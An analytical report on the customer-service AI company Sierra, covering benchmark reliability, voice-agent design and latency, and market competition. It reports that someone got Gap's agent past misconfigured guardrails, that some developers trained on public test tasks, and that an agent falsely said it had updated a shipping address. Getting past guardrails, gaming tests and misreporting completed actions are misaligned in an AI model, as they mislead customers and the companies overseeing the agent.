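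Two research groups replaced the simulated customer with people in 2026. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people online to play the customer in all 165 original tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models that played customers made the test easier than people did. They were more polite and tended to provide every detail at once, while a person might say only that they need help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages.

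Zhou and colleagues also found that customers often disagreed with the automatic grade. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and they considered 33% of the passes to be failures or only partial successes. The program may still have been right, because a customer can be pleased with a refund that the rules forbid, or may not notice that the agent has returned the wrong item. τ-bench measures only whether the record is correct, but a company also needs to know whether the customer was satisfied.

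In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on a smaller set of 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, with a more varied group of participants recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In a separate run of all the retail tasks, they changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's score varied from 67.0% to 75.9%. A nine-point gap between two agents could therefore come entirely from using different models to play the customer.

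With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, fairly close to its 50% average with simulated customers on the same tasks. But the two success rates differed widely on some tasks, in both directions. Where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. The typical gap between simulated and human results was 15.1 percentage points.

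Some of this is probably chance. The researchers ran each task five times to determine its difficulty, and an agent that can solve a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs in about a third of cases, making the task look impossible when it isn't. With three tasks at each level, a few such tasks could change the result noticeably.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between the dialects remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. They used a model from 2024, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. A company that serves the general public would still want to check its own agent for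 such a gap, because an overall resolution rate would not reveal it.

Simulated customers are hard to make more realistic. Zhou and colleagues instructed a model to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale, where people score 92.7 when compared with one another. The researchers suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks.

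### Errors in the tasks and the scoring

Yano and colleagues also found, when they translated the test into Japanese, that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, either because no agent could solve them or because they had more than one reasonable answer. In some tasks, the customer has several payment cards and the instruction doesn't specify which one to use. The agent has to guess, and it passes only if it picks the card in the answer key.

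Invalid tasks make good models look worse than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% on the English airline tasks that needed no repair but 27.8% on the six that did, so invalid tasks account for much of the gap between the best airline scores and 100%.

The second problem makes weak models look better. Sometimes a model returns an empty reply or a garbled tool call. The test program treated this as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and left the attempt out of the average if the fault persisted. Suppose that of a model's 100 attempts, 45 succeed, 15 fail and 40 end in empty replies. The model has solved 45%, but the program would report 45 ÷ 60, or 75%.

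Counting empty replies as failures cut the airline score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 93.3% to 28.7%, and its phone support score from 98.7% to 52.0%. The strongest models' scores changed much less, and GLM-5.2 still scored 98.2% on phone support. Near-perfect phone support scores are therefore possible, but a small model's place near the top of a ranking is somewhat suspect unless the tester counted empty replies as failures.

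Sierra corrected airline, retail and phone support tasks in the March 2026 version. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and some came from Anthropic. Yano and colleagues still found invalid tasks after earlier revisions, and they fixed both the tasks and the scoring in their own version. The airline and retail scores in the table above use their corrected scoring but the original English tasks.

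Because the tasks are public, developers can also train on them. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) openly trained a model on all 165 original tasks, then tested it on τ²-bench, which has the same shop and airline with revised rules. The model scored 67.3% on retail and 45.4% on airline, but 28.3% on phone support, which was not part of its training. Phone support may have been harder for a model of that size, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from training on the tasks.

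In December 2025, researchers at Princeton removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline*, their public ranking, after finding that the agent's instructions contained examples from the test. High airline and retail scores are therefore weaker evidence of general ability than they were in 2024.

### What is known about Sierra's own agents

Sierra published two performance figures when it announced the May funding round, a resolution rate of over 70% at Singtel and an 80% cut in the time Cigna takes to authenticate a patient. Sierra did not name anyone who had measured or checked either figure, so both are best read as Sierra's claims about its own customers.

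Neither figure comes with a baseline to show how much the agent improved results. Singtel presumably had some automated service before Sierra. If that service had already settled 50% of conversations, a rise to 70% would cut the number that reach an employee from 500 to 300 in every 1,000, or by 40%. If it had settled 65%, the same 70% rate would cut the number by only 14%.

Cigna's 80% cut in authentication time has a similar problem. If authentication used to take a minute, the agent saves 48 seconds, which is 8% of a ten-minute call. The faster check is also an improvement only if it is at least as accurate as the old one, and Sierra did not report how often the agent rejects the right person or accepts the wrong one. At a health insurer, accepting the wrong person could disclose someone's medical information.

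Singtel's 70% is also not comparable with a score of 70% on τ-bench. In some of the other 30% of Singtel's conversations, the agent may have correctly recognised that it could not help and transferred the customer, while the missing 30% on τ-bench are mostly mistakes. A conversation can also count as resolved even if the agent gave a wrong answer that the customer believed. A client would learn more from the share of refunds, payments and account changes that its staff later had to reverse, but Sierra has not published that figure.

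Independent testers have mostly concentrated on the models. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents on a corrected set of airline tasks by consistency, predictability, robustness and safety as well as accuracy. This is closer to what a company would want to know before buying, but it doesn't cover the agents Sierra's customers use. No comparable public test of those agents seems to exist, though large clients may well run their own.

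The best-documented failure involved the clothing retailer Gap and happened before the May round, when Sierra was valued at $10 billion. McLaughlin and Holmes reported in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that someone persuaded the agent on Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and that Sierra apologised to Gap. According to EMARKETER, Sierra's head of communications, Rachel Whetstone, said the same person had attacked the agents of more than a dozen clients. She said Sierra's system had stopped every attempt except the one at Gap, where the guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured".

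If Whetstone's account is complete, the guardrails worked wherever Sierra or its client had set them up properly. That is somewhat reassuring about the technology, but less so about the setup, which Sierra has to repeat for hundreds of customers. τ-bench is little help in judging this risk, because its simulated customers want a refund or a different flight and are not trying to break the agent. The mistake only embarrassed Gap, but a similar one in an agent that can pay insurance claims could cost the client money before anyone noticed.

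## Telephone agents and the Cerebral Valley Voice Summit

Gap's agent answered typed messages, and nearly all the test scores above also come from text. But about 80% of customer service in the United States happens by phone, according to Sacra's *Sierra Becomes Primary Voice Channel*, so Sierra cannot take over much of its clients' service work unless its agents can handle calls. Sierra called the telephone "the last remaining analog channel" when it announced the May round.

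Sierra began selling voice agents in October 2024, on the same day Zendesk did, according to The Letter Two's *Sierra Gives Its AI Agents a Voice* (2024). Sacra reports that voice had overtaken text as Sierra's main channel by October 2025, but Sierra's account implies an earlier date. When it bought the voice startup Receptive AI, Sierra wrote that voice was already its biggest channel, "just over a year since launching our platform". The post is undated, but Sierra launched in February 2024, so the post is probably from the spring of 2025. Sierra did not say whether it was counting conversations, minutes or revenue.

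### Two ways to build a telephone agent

Most telephone agents are voice cascades, which means that three separate models work one after another. If a caller asks to return a water bottle, a cascade works like this:

1. A detector decides that the caller has stopped speaking, and a speech-to-text model produces a transcript.
2. A language model reads the transcript, calls tools to find the order and check the returns policy, and writes a reply.
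3. A text-to-speech model turns the reply into sound, usually starting before the language model has finished writing.

A direct speech-to-speech model replaces this chain with a single model:

1. A detector still decides when the caller has finished.
2. The model processes the sound itself, including tone and pace, which a transcript leaves out. It can call the same tools as a cascade.
3. The model generates the spoken reply without writing it out first.

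Sierra described its system as a cascade in an October 2025 post, *Engineering low-latency voice agents*. The system can also run direct models, but Sierra said large companies usually need more reliability, capability and oversight than those models offer.

### The delay before a reply

People notice even short silences on the phone. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) gives target times for a simple cascade, measured from when the caller stops speaking to when they hear the reply. Twilio, which sells telephone services to developers, describes the targets as a starting point that better engineering can improve on.

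| Stage | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Sound travels from the phone to the network | 40 |
| Incoming buffer | 30 |
| Decoding | 25 |
| Speech to text, including detecting the end of speech | 350 |
| Language model produces its first words | 375 |
| Text to speech produces its first sound | 100 |
| Outgoing buffer | 30 |
| Handoffs between services, re-encoding and the trip back | 165 |
| **Total** | **1,115** |

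The time for the last stage is Twilio's total minus the 950 milliseconds Twilio lists for the other stages. Eight handoffs of about 10 milliseconds each would account for roughly half of that time.

The three models take up 74% of the total. Twilio sets an upper limit of 1,400 milliseconds for the whole turn, but its upper limits for the three models add up to 1,500. If all three reached their limits in the same turn, the caller would wait 1,790 milliseconds.

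The budget also leaves out the time that tool calls take. If finding the order takes 400 milliseconds and the language model then has to run for another 375 milliseconds to read the result, the delay grows from 1,115 to 1,890 milliseconds. A supervisor model that took another 300 milliseconds to check the reply would bring it to almost 2.2 seconds.

To shorten the delay before a reply, Sierra retrieves a known customer's orders as soon as the call starts, runs independent checks in parallel, and stores audio of common phrases. It also sends the same request to several model providers and uses the first valid answer. During a longer wait, the agent might say, "Let me pull up your order details." Sierra doesn't count such phrases as a reply when it measures delay, but it has not published the delays it achieves.

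Telephone agents have difficulty telling when a caller has finished speaking. A simple detector waits for about half a second of silence, so it may cut off a caller who pauses to look for an order number. A more advanced detector also uses the caller's words and intonation. It usually responds sooner, but an accent or unusual speech pattern can cause it to keep waiting after the caller has finished. Sierra trained its own detector for noisy calls and says it reacts hundreds of milliseconds sooner than those on the market.

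### Accuracy, accents and smooth conversation

The best public comparison of the two designs is *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at ServiceNow, a business software company. *EVA-Bench* tested seven cascades, three direct models and two hybrids on 213 tasks involving airlines, staff services in healthcare and technical support. A simulated caller spoke to each system, which attempted every task five times.

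An agent passed the accuracy measure if it left the database in the correct state, followed the rules, stuck to the facts, and pronounced details such as confirmation codes correctly. To pass the experience measure, it had to reply at the right time, keep its answers short, and move the conversation forward.

| Measure | Cascades | Direct models |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pass rate for accuracy | 50% | 47% |
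| Average score for keeping to rules and facts (0 to 1) | 0.27 to 0.75 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Average score for timing (0 to 1) | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Change in completed tasks with a French accent | −10 points | No significant change |
| Change with coffee shop noise | −10 points | −4 points |
| Change with both | −19 points | Within 5 points |

The most accurate cascade, which used GPT-5.4 as its language model, passed on experience in fewer than 1% of calls. When it had to use a tool, callers waited more than five seconds on average. OpenAI's direct model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, passed on accuracy in 47% of calls and on experience in 57%. No system exceeded 50% on both measures.

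Both designs performed inconsistently. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had a 28% chance of passing on accuracy in all five attempts at the same task, and the GPT-5.4 cascade had a 22% chance.

Bogavelli and colleagues used each system's standard settings for detecting the end of speech. A company that had spent years adjusting its cascade would probably get better timing, and this is part of what Sierra sells. So the table is better evidence about the two designs than about Sierra's own agents.

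Cascades are more sensitive to accents because the language model receives only the transcript, so it cannot check a wrong order number against the audio. A transcriber that gets each character right 99% of the time would get a ten-character code right only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Among the seven cascades, those that transcribed names and codes more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93.

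On real service calls in five languages, Sierra found that Google's Chirp-3 was the most accurate transcription service but among the slowest, while Deepgram's Nova-3 was nearly eight times faster. Sierra's *Voice AI is only as good as what it hears* describes how the company combines several services and compares their transcripts. By Sierra's own measurements, this produces about 25% fewer meaning-changing errors than the best single service.

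Sierra also gives the transcribers information from the customer's record. The name Caitlyn, for example, has at least four spellings, and the record shows which one to expect. Sierra reports that this raised the rate of successful identity checks by over 25% for its financial clients. But giving a transcriber the expected name may also make it more likely to produce that name when the caller said a different one. As with Cigna's faster checks, Sierra gave no figure for such mistakes.

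Cascades are easier to check than direct models. A supervisor can compare the written reply with the client's policy before the caller hears anything, and engineers can later see whether the transcriber or the language model made a mistake. With the direct models, Bogavelli and colleagues had to transcribe the agent's speech afterwards to grade it. For a bank or an insurer, being able to check replies may matter more than getting them faster.

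### The summit of 6 May 2026

Two days after Sierra announced the $950 million round, Taylor spoke about voice agents at the first Cerebral Valley Voice Summit in San Francisco. Newcomer's *Announcing the Cerebral Valley Voice Summit* describes it as a one-day, invitation-only event. The journalist Eric Newcomer hosted it with Max Child and James Wilsterman, who run the voice products company Weekend, and over 200 founders, investors and operators attended. Some speakers came from companies that sold components for cascades, including AssemblyAI, which was also a sponsor.

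Taylor thought voice AI was still at an early stage. "It feels like we're in this stage of the internet before broadband," he said, according to Newcomer. Dial-up internet was useful but too slow for services such as streaming video. If the comparison is right, faster voice models will let Sierra's agents take on calls they can't handle well today. Faster models could also make Sierra's workarounds for the limits of current ones less valuable.

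According to Newcomer's *Customer Support & Dictation Loom Large*, Taylor also told the audience that Sierra's agents had already spoken to one another by phone, and joked that to his knowledge they "weren't conspiring". He apparently didn't explain how this happened. The calls may have been about billing, since Sierra's agents handle payment matters between healthcare providers and insurers, and both sides could be using one. The story is only weak evidence that the agents are fairly widespread, because a single call would be enough to make it true. Phone calls are an inefficient way for two programs to communicate, because each has to turn text into sound for the other to transcribe.

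Cascades were the dominant design at the time, but many at the summit expected direct models to improve. Russ d'Sa, founder of LiveKit, which helps companies build voice agents, explained that speed also affects intelligence because every millisecond saved in sending sound back and forth leaves the model more time to work on its answer.

Speakers disagreed about how human an agent should sound. Justin Uberti, OpenAI's head of realtime AI, said an agent had to be "a great talker, a real conversationalist", though he acknowledged that adding intelligence could make the conversation worse. The results from Bogavelli and colleagues support that concern, since the most accurate cascades were also slow. Dylan Fox, the founder of AssemblyAI, argued that people don't necessarily want every agent to pretend to be alive. Customer service may need less charm than Uberti suggested, but callers still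 have to be able to interrupt, and a long silence is annoying even from an agent that doesn't try to sound human.

Scott Stephenson of the speech technology company Deepgram proposed a test that an agent passes if a person talks to it for five minutes without realising it is software. He said no model had passed, but predicted one would by the end of 2026, helped by better memory of the conversation.

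In early December, no company appeared to have announced passing Stephenson's test. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), published in July, noted that voice models were approaching the top scores on many tests but that something about them "still feels off". For example, a model's voice could seem to change from one person's to another's. It may never be clear whether the forecast came true, because Stephenson's test is personal and has no published rules. Brandon Yang of Cartesia, which makes text-to-speech models, pointed out at the summit that people differ on what counts as natural speech. The result matters little for Sierra, because an agent that introduces itself as software can't pass the test, however well it handles the call.

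### How far voice agents trail text agents

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a study by Sierra's researchers, measures how much worse agents perform when they have to speak instead of type. The researchers turned 278 of the company's retail, airline and phone support tasks into simulated calls. A language model wrote the caller's words and a synthetic voice spoke them. The caller and agent exchanged sound every 200 milliseconds, so they could talk over each other. A program graded the final database, as it does in the text version.

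In the clean condition, callers had American accents and did not interrupt, and there was no background noise. The realistic condition added other accents, street and indoor noise, lost fragments of sound, coughs, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room. Ray and colleagues tested direct models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, but no cascades.

GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice models completed 31% to 51% in the clean condition and 26% to 38% in the realistic one. The best clean result was close to the 54% for GPT-4.1, a text model without extended reasoning. This suggests that much of the gap came from having little time to reason, and only part of it from mishearing.

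Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately to the retail tasks. Accents lowered the average success rate by 10 points, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied by model. The success rate of xAI's model fell from 48% to 30%, while Google's lost only about a point. Bogavelli and colleagues found that accents caused no significant loss of accuracy in direct models, but they tested different models and only a French accent. A company would have to test the exact model it planned to use.

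Each model also had a different conversational weakness. OpenAI's responded to every caller but reacted to nearly all the coughs and asides it should have ignored. xAI's interrupted callers almost once per turn, and Google's failed to respond to nearly a third of the callers' turns.

Two reviewers went through 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for 77 of them. The most common obstacle was the identity check, because agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out. In one call, the agent said it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't, and the customer might not find out until the parcel went to the wrong house.

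Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, published three days before the funding announcement, reported that the best score by a voice model rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The April score came from xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which can reason during a call, and was 79% of the best text score at the time.

In another run of the test, Artificial Analysis measured a lower score for the same model, 52.1%, or 61% of the text score, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. Differences in the simulated caller or the settings could explain some of this gap. Text agents have also improved since, so voice agents may be further behind than either percentage suggests.

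In August, *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) reported a harder test of five direct models, with 3,825 conversations. The tasks covered banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics, as well as guiding a pedestrian through a city. In the business tasks, the caller had already tried self-service without success, and the agent had to look up the rules during the call.

Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 came first again, with 49.0%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 with 43.3%. One system's success rate ranged from 20.0% to 67.4% depending on the subject, so a good result on travel calls does little to predict how an agent will handle insurance claims. Bhosale and colleagues did not run text agents on the same tasks, so their scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from speech.

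### What newer voice models have changed

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 the day after the summit. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2 for Live Voice AI and New Voice API Models* reports that developers can choose how much the model reasons, and that it can say something like "let me check that" while it uses a tool. It can also keep track of a conversation four times as long as before. These changes made little difference to the number of tasks it completed in the Artificial Analysis run, where it scored 39.8% at a high reasoning setting, one point more than GPT-Realtime-1.5.

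GPT-Live, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July, was a bigger change. Its voice model is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the model therefore doesn't need a separate detector to decide when the caller has finished. When a question needs more thought or a tool, the voice model passes it to a text model and keeps talking while it waits for the result.

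Developers have been able to use GPT-Live-1 for phone calls since September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points above GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a test of pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. With GPT-6 Astra as the text model, it also ranked first on the voice version of Sierra's customer service test. Using a separate text model partly solves the problem Uberti described at the summit, because the model that talks no longer has to do the difficult reasoning.

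The voice layer costs $0.05 a minute, so a five-minute call would cost $0.25 before any charge for the text model or the phone line. If the agent resolved 70% of such calls, the voice layer would cost about $0.36 per resolution, or 24% of the $1.50 that Sacra estimates Sierra charges for each one.

Checking a full-duplex agent is also more complicated. GPT-Live-1 supplies transcripts, but OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* warns that a transcript alone misses important failures. It advises developers to trace each request from the caller's words to the tools the agent used and the result it reported. A supervisor may have less time to stop a mistake before the caller hears it.

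Sierra could use a model like this for the conversation and keep its own policies, supervisors and connections to clients' systems behind it. But some of its work on transcription and detecting the end of speech would then be worth less, and its competitors can rent the same model. One OpenAI customer that handles calls from patients said GPT-Live-1 had let it delete 23,000 lines of code from its cascade.

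## Competition from rivals, software incumbents and model suppliers

Sierra's rivals can rent the same voice and language models, and many want the same customers. At the time of the May round, Taylor described Sierra as "multiples larger" than the next biggest company. Revenue estimates roughly support this if he meant startups that sell only service agents, but not if Salesforce is included. In June, Salesforce agreed to buy one of Sierra's largest rivals.

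### How far ahead Sierra is

Decagon is probably the closest match to Sierra. Both companies are based in San Francisco and started in 2023. Decagon sells agents that answer customers by chat, email, text message and phone. In January 2026, Coatue Management and Index Ventures led a $250 million round that tripled Decagon's valuation to $4.5 billion.

Sierra's ARR was probably between $165 million and $200 million in early May. The table compares this with estimates for its rivals on the same date. The estimates for Decagon, Parloa and Fin as a whole start from Sacra's figures for other months and assume steady growth.

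| Rival | ARR in early May 2026 | Size of Sierra in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Decagon | about $66 million | 2.5 to 3 times as large |
| Parloa | about $67 million | 2.5 to 3 times as large |
| Wonderful | below $70 million | more than 2.3 times as large |
| Fin, AI agent only | about $100 million | 1.6 to 2 times as large |
| Fin, whole company | about $370 million | about half as large |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | $1.2 billion | a sixth to a seventh as large |

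Fin's agent was resolving more than 2 million cases a week, according to *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B* (Deutscher, 2026). At the list price of $0.99 per case, 104 million cases a year would bring in $103 million, which fits the more than $100 million that GTMnow reported for the agent. Large customers may pay less than the list price.

Agentforce is Salesforce's suite for building AI agents. Salesforce (2026) put Agentforce's ARR at $1.2 billion for the quarter that ended in April, up 205% in a year. Companies also use Agentforce for work other than customer service, so the whole figure isn't comparable with Sierra's. But if customer service accounted for only a fifth of it, that would be $240 million, more than Sierra's ARR in May.

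Taylor's claim is therefore fair as a statement about startups, and Sierra has kept its lead over them since. In August, Decagon reached $100 million, a quarter of what Sierra reported two months later. From the end of 2025, Decagon grew at an annualized rate of roughly 240% through August and Sierra at about 285% through October, although a company four times as large would normally grow more slowly.

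Investors already pay a premium for Sierra's lead. At their latest valuations, Decagon, Parloa and Wonderful are together worth $12.5 billion, or 56 times their combined revenue of about $222 million. Sierra's multiple in November was 75. An investor who doubted that Sierra, the leader in spring 2026, would still lead in 2031 could in principle have bought shares in all three rivals for less per dollar of revenue, though private companies choose their investors.

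### What a lower price is worth to a customer

Sierra seems to charge more than Fin. Sacra estimates that Sierra charges about $1.50 per resolution, while Fin charges $0.99. At a million resolutions a year, the difference is $510,000. However, a large company loses much more when agents fail and employees have to take over.

Suppose a retailer has a million customer contacts a year, and each one that an agent can't resolve costs $12 in staff time. Sierra's agent resolves 70% and Fin's resolves 65% (both rates are invented):

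- **Sierra:** 700,000 × $1.50 + 300,000 × $12 = $4.65 million
- **Fin:** 650,000 × $0.99 + 350,000 × $12 = about $4.84 million

Sierra is cheaper overall despite its higher fee. At these prices, the two cost the same if its agent's resolution rate is only about three percentage points higher than Fin's. This is a good argument for Sierra's price if its agent really is better.

That is hard to establish. Salesforce cites an average resolution rate of 76% for Fin, higher than the "over 70%" that Sierra reported for Singtel, but the companies may count resolutions differently, and Fin's many small customers may get easier questions. A large buyer could find out by giving each agent a random half of the same calls for a month and having its own staff count the resolutions. If a rival's agent does equally well, the extra $510,000 buys no better performance, and the buyer can use the rival's offer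 to push Sierra's price down.

### Salesforce's purchase of Fin

Salesforce agreed on 15 June 2026 to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. Fin started in 2011 as Intercom, selling software that support staff use to answer customers, and renamed itself after its AI agent in March 2026. Salesforce expected to complete the purchase in the quarter beginning in November, but the deal closed on 10 September (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*). Fin is now part of Salesforce's AI Labs and still serves its existing customers.

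Salesforce bought Fin for 9 times its ARR, which was about $400 million in September. Sierra had about the same ARR in October, and its investors valued it at $30 billion, more than eight times Fin's price. The gap is more striking because Salesforce bought control of Fin, for which buyers usually pay extra, while Sierra's investors bought a small share.

Fin's slower growth, 27% a year, probably explains most of the difference. At Fin's multiple, Sierra would need $3.3 billion in ARR to be worth $30 billion. It would reach that in about three years if it kept doubling every year, or in almost nine if it grew at Fin's rate.

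The multiple of 9 times ARR also averages two different businesses. If about $100 million of Fin's ARR came from its agent, the other $300 million came mainly from the older help-desk software. If Salesforce valued the older business at five times ARR, or $1.5 billion, it paid $2.1 billion for the agent, or 21 times ARR. That is still far below Sierra's multiple of 75.

Sierra also has fewer customers than Fin, and they pay more on average. Salesforce says Fin has more than 30,000 customers, while Deutscher says about 12,000, possibly because the lower figure covers only companies that use the AI agent. At the higher count, Fin's average customer pays about $13,000 a year. Sierra has "hundreds" of customers, so its average must be at least $400,000. Sierra's investors are paying partly for the chance that these larger contracts will grow.

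Salesforce may be willing to pay far more than 9 times revenue for a young company. Business Insider reported that the company had held talks to buy Listen Labs, whose AI interviews consumers for market research, for around $2 billion. Dina calculates that price as 67 times revenue and notes that the talks could still fail. Fin's low multiple is therefore weak evidence that buyers have lost interest in AI companies, and better evidence of what Sierra might be worth if its growth slowed to 27%.

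### Agentforce and Zendesk

For Sierra, Agentforce is probably a bigger threat than Fin. Salesforce said Fin's ready-made agents would especially suit small and medium-sized companies that need to launch quickly, and described Agentforce as deeply customisable. Salesforce can now offer both, but Sierra sells mainly to companies that want a tailored agent, such as banks. Salesforce already supplies many of these companies with the software that holds their customer records.

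An agent needs customer records to do its work. If a bank keeps its customer histories in Salesforce, Sierra's agent has to read and update them through connections that Salesforce controls. Salesforce could make its own agent easier to connect, include it in a larger contract at a discount, or charge competitors more for access. But it would risk annoying customers, who want to use their own data as they like.

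Sierra has so far won business from Salesforce customers despite Salesforce's position. The Information names SiriusXM and Sonos among them, and describes the rivalry between Taylor and his former boss, Benioff, as one of the most personal in Silicon Valley. But SiriusXM and Sonos were already Sierra clients at its launch in February 2024, before Salesforce had much of an AI agent to sell. Renewals in 2026 and 2027 will be a harder test of whether Sierra can keep such customers.

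Zendesk has a similar advantage with companies whose support staff use its software, and it is also moving to outcome fees. Zendesk and Salesforce can also lose money on AI agents for a while because they earn money elsewhere. Sierra can cover such losses from its more than $1 billion in cash, but it has no older business to support it.

### Model suppliers as competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic affect Sierra's profits by setting the price of the models it uses and by selling those models to companies it wants as customers. A bank that already has a contract with OpenAI could ask its own engineers to build a service agent, or OpenAI could build one for it.

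A model supplier would have lower costs than Sierra. In the invented example from the discussion of outcome fees, Sierra charges $2 per resolution and spends $0.60 per conversation, including $0.40 on models. If the model costs the supplier only $0.16 to run, its own service agent would cost $0.36 per conversation. At a 70% resolution rate, the supplier could charge $1.66 per resolution and earn the same gross profit per conversation as Sierra does at $2.

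Google, OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how directly they compete in this market. Google's cloud division sells software for building contact centre agents. OpenAI sells developers most of the parts for a telephone agent, including the GPT-Live-1 voice model and a text model for reasoning, but someone still has to connect them to a company's systems and test the result. Anthropic's models can also do the reasoning.

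Anthropic was also one of Fin's customers in June, according to Deutscher. It bought software for its own customer service even though it has some of the best language models in the world, which supports Sierra's view that the model is only part of the product. The purchase may also just mean that Anthropic's engineers had more valuable work to do, which could change if service agents became a large enough market.

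In June, Meta, which also develops its own models, introduced an agent to help businesses with their daily operations, as Reuters reported in *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026). *오픈AI·앤트로픽 이어 메타도 AI B2B 승부수* (유, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Newsway, describes two versions, one for small firms with little technical infrastructure and the other a platform on which large companies can build their own agents. On 28 September, Meta started a division for business customers, Meta Enterprise Platform, and hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to run it (Meta, 2026).

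Meta owns WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where many people already message companies, so it could offer businesses an agent inside those apps. This matters most for small firms and least for banks and insurers, whose customers mainly phone.

Sierra says it can switch model suppliers and that most of its value comes from setting up and maintaining agents for each client. It uses several models and can move a task to a cheaper or better one, so one supplier can't easily raise prices alone. It also connects the agent to old billing and claims systems, tests it against the client's rules and corrects it after launch. A supplier that wanted to sell finished agents would have to hire people to do this for every client, and it would earn a lower margin than it does from selling model use.

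Sierra's ability to switch models protects it well against higher model prices, but less well against new competitors, which can switch models too. Its knowledge of each client's business may also protect it less than it first appears. In its November announcement, Sierra credited the client with "deep domain expertise" and itself with experience in AI. If the client wrote the rules and keeps the records of past conversations, it can give both to another vendor.

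Sierra's Ghostwriter drafts agents automatically, which reduces the work of moving a client to Sierra. A similar tool from a rival would make it easier for that client to leave. The client would still need time to rebuild connections to its systems and repeat months of testing, so a bank would be unlikely to switch for a small discount. But switching is likely to become easier as these tools improve.

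### Fin's Apex model

Sierra could also depend less on suppliers by training its own models. Fin has done this with Apex, an existing model that it trained further for customer support and introduced in February 2026. Fin says Apex solved 2.8% more cases than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, released a few weeks earlier, and started its replies faster.

The improvement in resolutions is small. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 70% of a million conversations, 2.8% more would mean 719,600 resolutions instead of 700,000, or about $19,400 in extra revenue at $0.99 each. The lower cost of running a smaller or specialised model could be worth much more. A saving of $0.05 per conversation would add up to $50,000, though Fin has to recover its training costs from such savings.

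Apex is good evidence that a company with millions of service conversations can match a supplier's model on this narrow job, but weaker evidence that such a company can do without suppliers. Fin measured the result itself and chose a mid-range Anthropic model for the comparison, and Apex powers only some of Fin's features. New general models also come out every few months, so Fin must continue training to keep up. A company that starts from an existing model still needs someone to make that model available.

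Sierra already fine-tunes models for some tasks and has plenty of conversations to learn from, so it could probably train its own models, as Fin has, where its clients' contracts allow it. That would protect Sierra's margin against OpenAI and Anthropic, but wouldn't give it much of an advantage over other sellers of service agents, since Decagon could do the same.

### Taylor's and Alphabet's interests on both sides

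Taylor runs Sierra, which buys models from OpenAI, and he also chairs OpenAI's board. The two companies' interests conflict over the price of models, and would conflict more seriously if OpenAI decided to sell a finished customer service agent. Sierra's rivals may also worry about his role, because startups that use OpenAI's models are buying from a company whose chair runs their biggest competitor.

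The known safeguard is Taylor's promise, made when Sierra launched in 2024, to step aside from decisions in which the companies might overlap. This works best for a single, clearly defined vote. If OpenAI's directors had to decide whether to enter customer service, Taylor could leave the meeting. It works less well for information he hears when the board discusses budgets, product plans and the cost of computing. If he learned that prices would fall by half next year, he couldn't forget it when planning Sierra's contracts.

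The overlap has also grown since 2024. OpenAI now sells models designed for phone conversations, and both OpenAI and Sierra want to automate more of the work of large businesses. As the promise covers more subjects, Taylor can do less as OpenAI's chair. He can't easily step aside at Sierra, because choosing and paying for models is a normal part of running the company, though he could leave particular negotiations with OpenAI to Bavor.

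None of this is evidence that Taylor has favoured either company. Sierra buys from several suppliers, and a client would probably notice if Sierra kept using a worse model out of loyalty to OpenAI. Investors may even see the connection as an advantage, because someone who chairs OpenAI understands where the technology is going. But Taylor may one day have to choose between the two jobs.

Alphabet's position is a milder version of the same problem. Google sells competing software, but Alphabet's venture fund GV co-led the May round, and Sierra lists GV among the investors that bought more shares in November. All the May investors together received about 6.0% of Sierra. If GV took a third of that, its share would be worth a little under $600 million at the November price, which is too small for Alphabet to influence what Google does.

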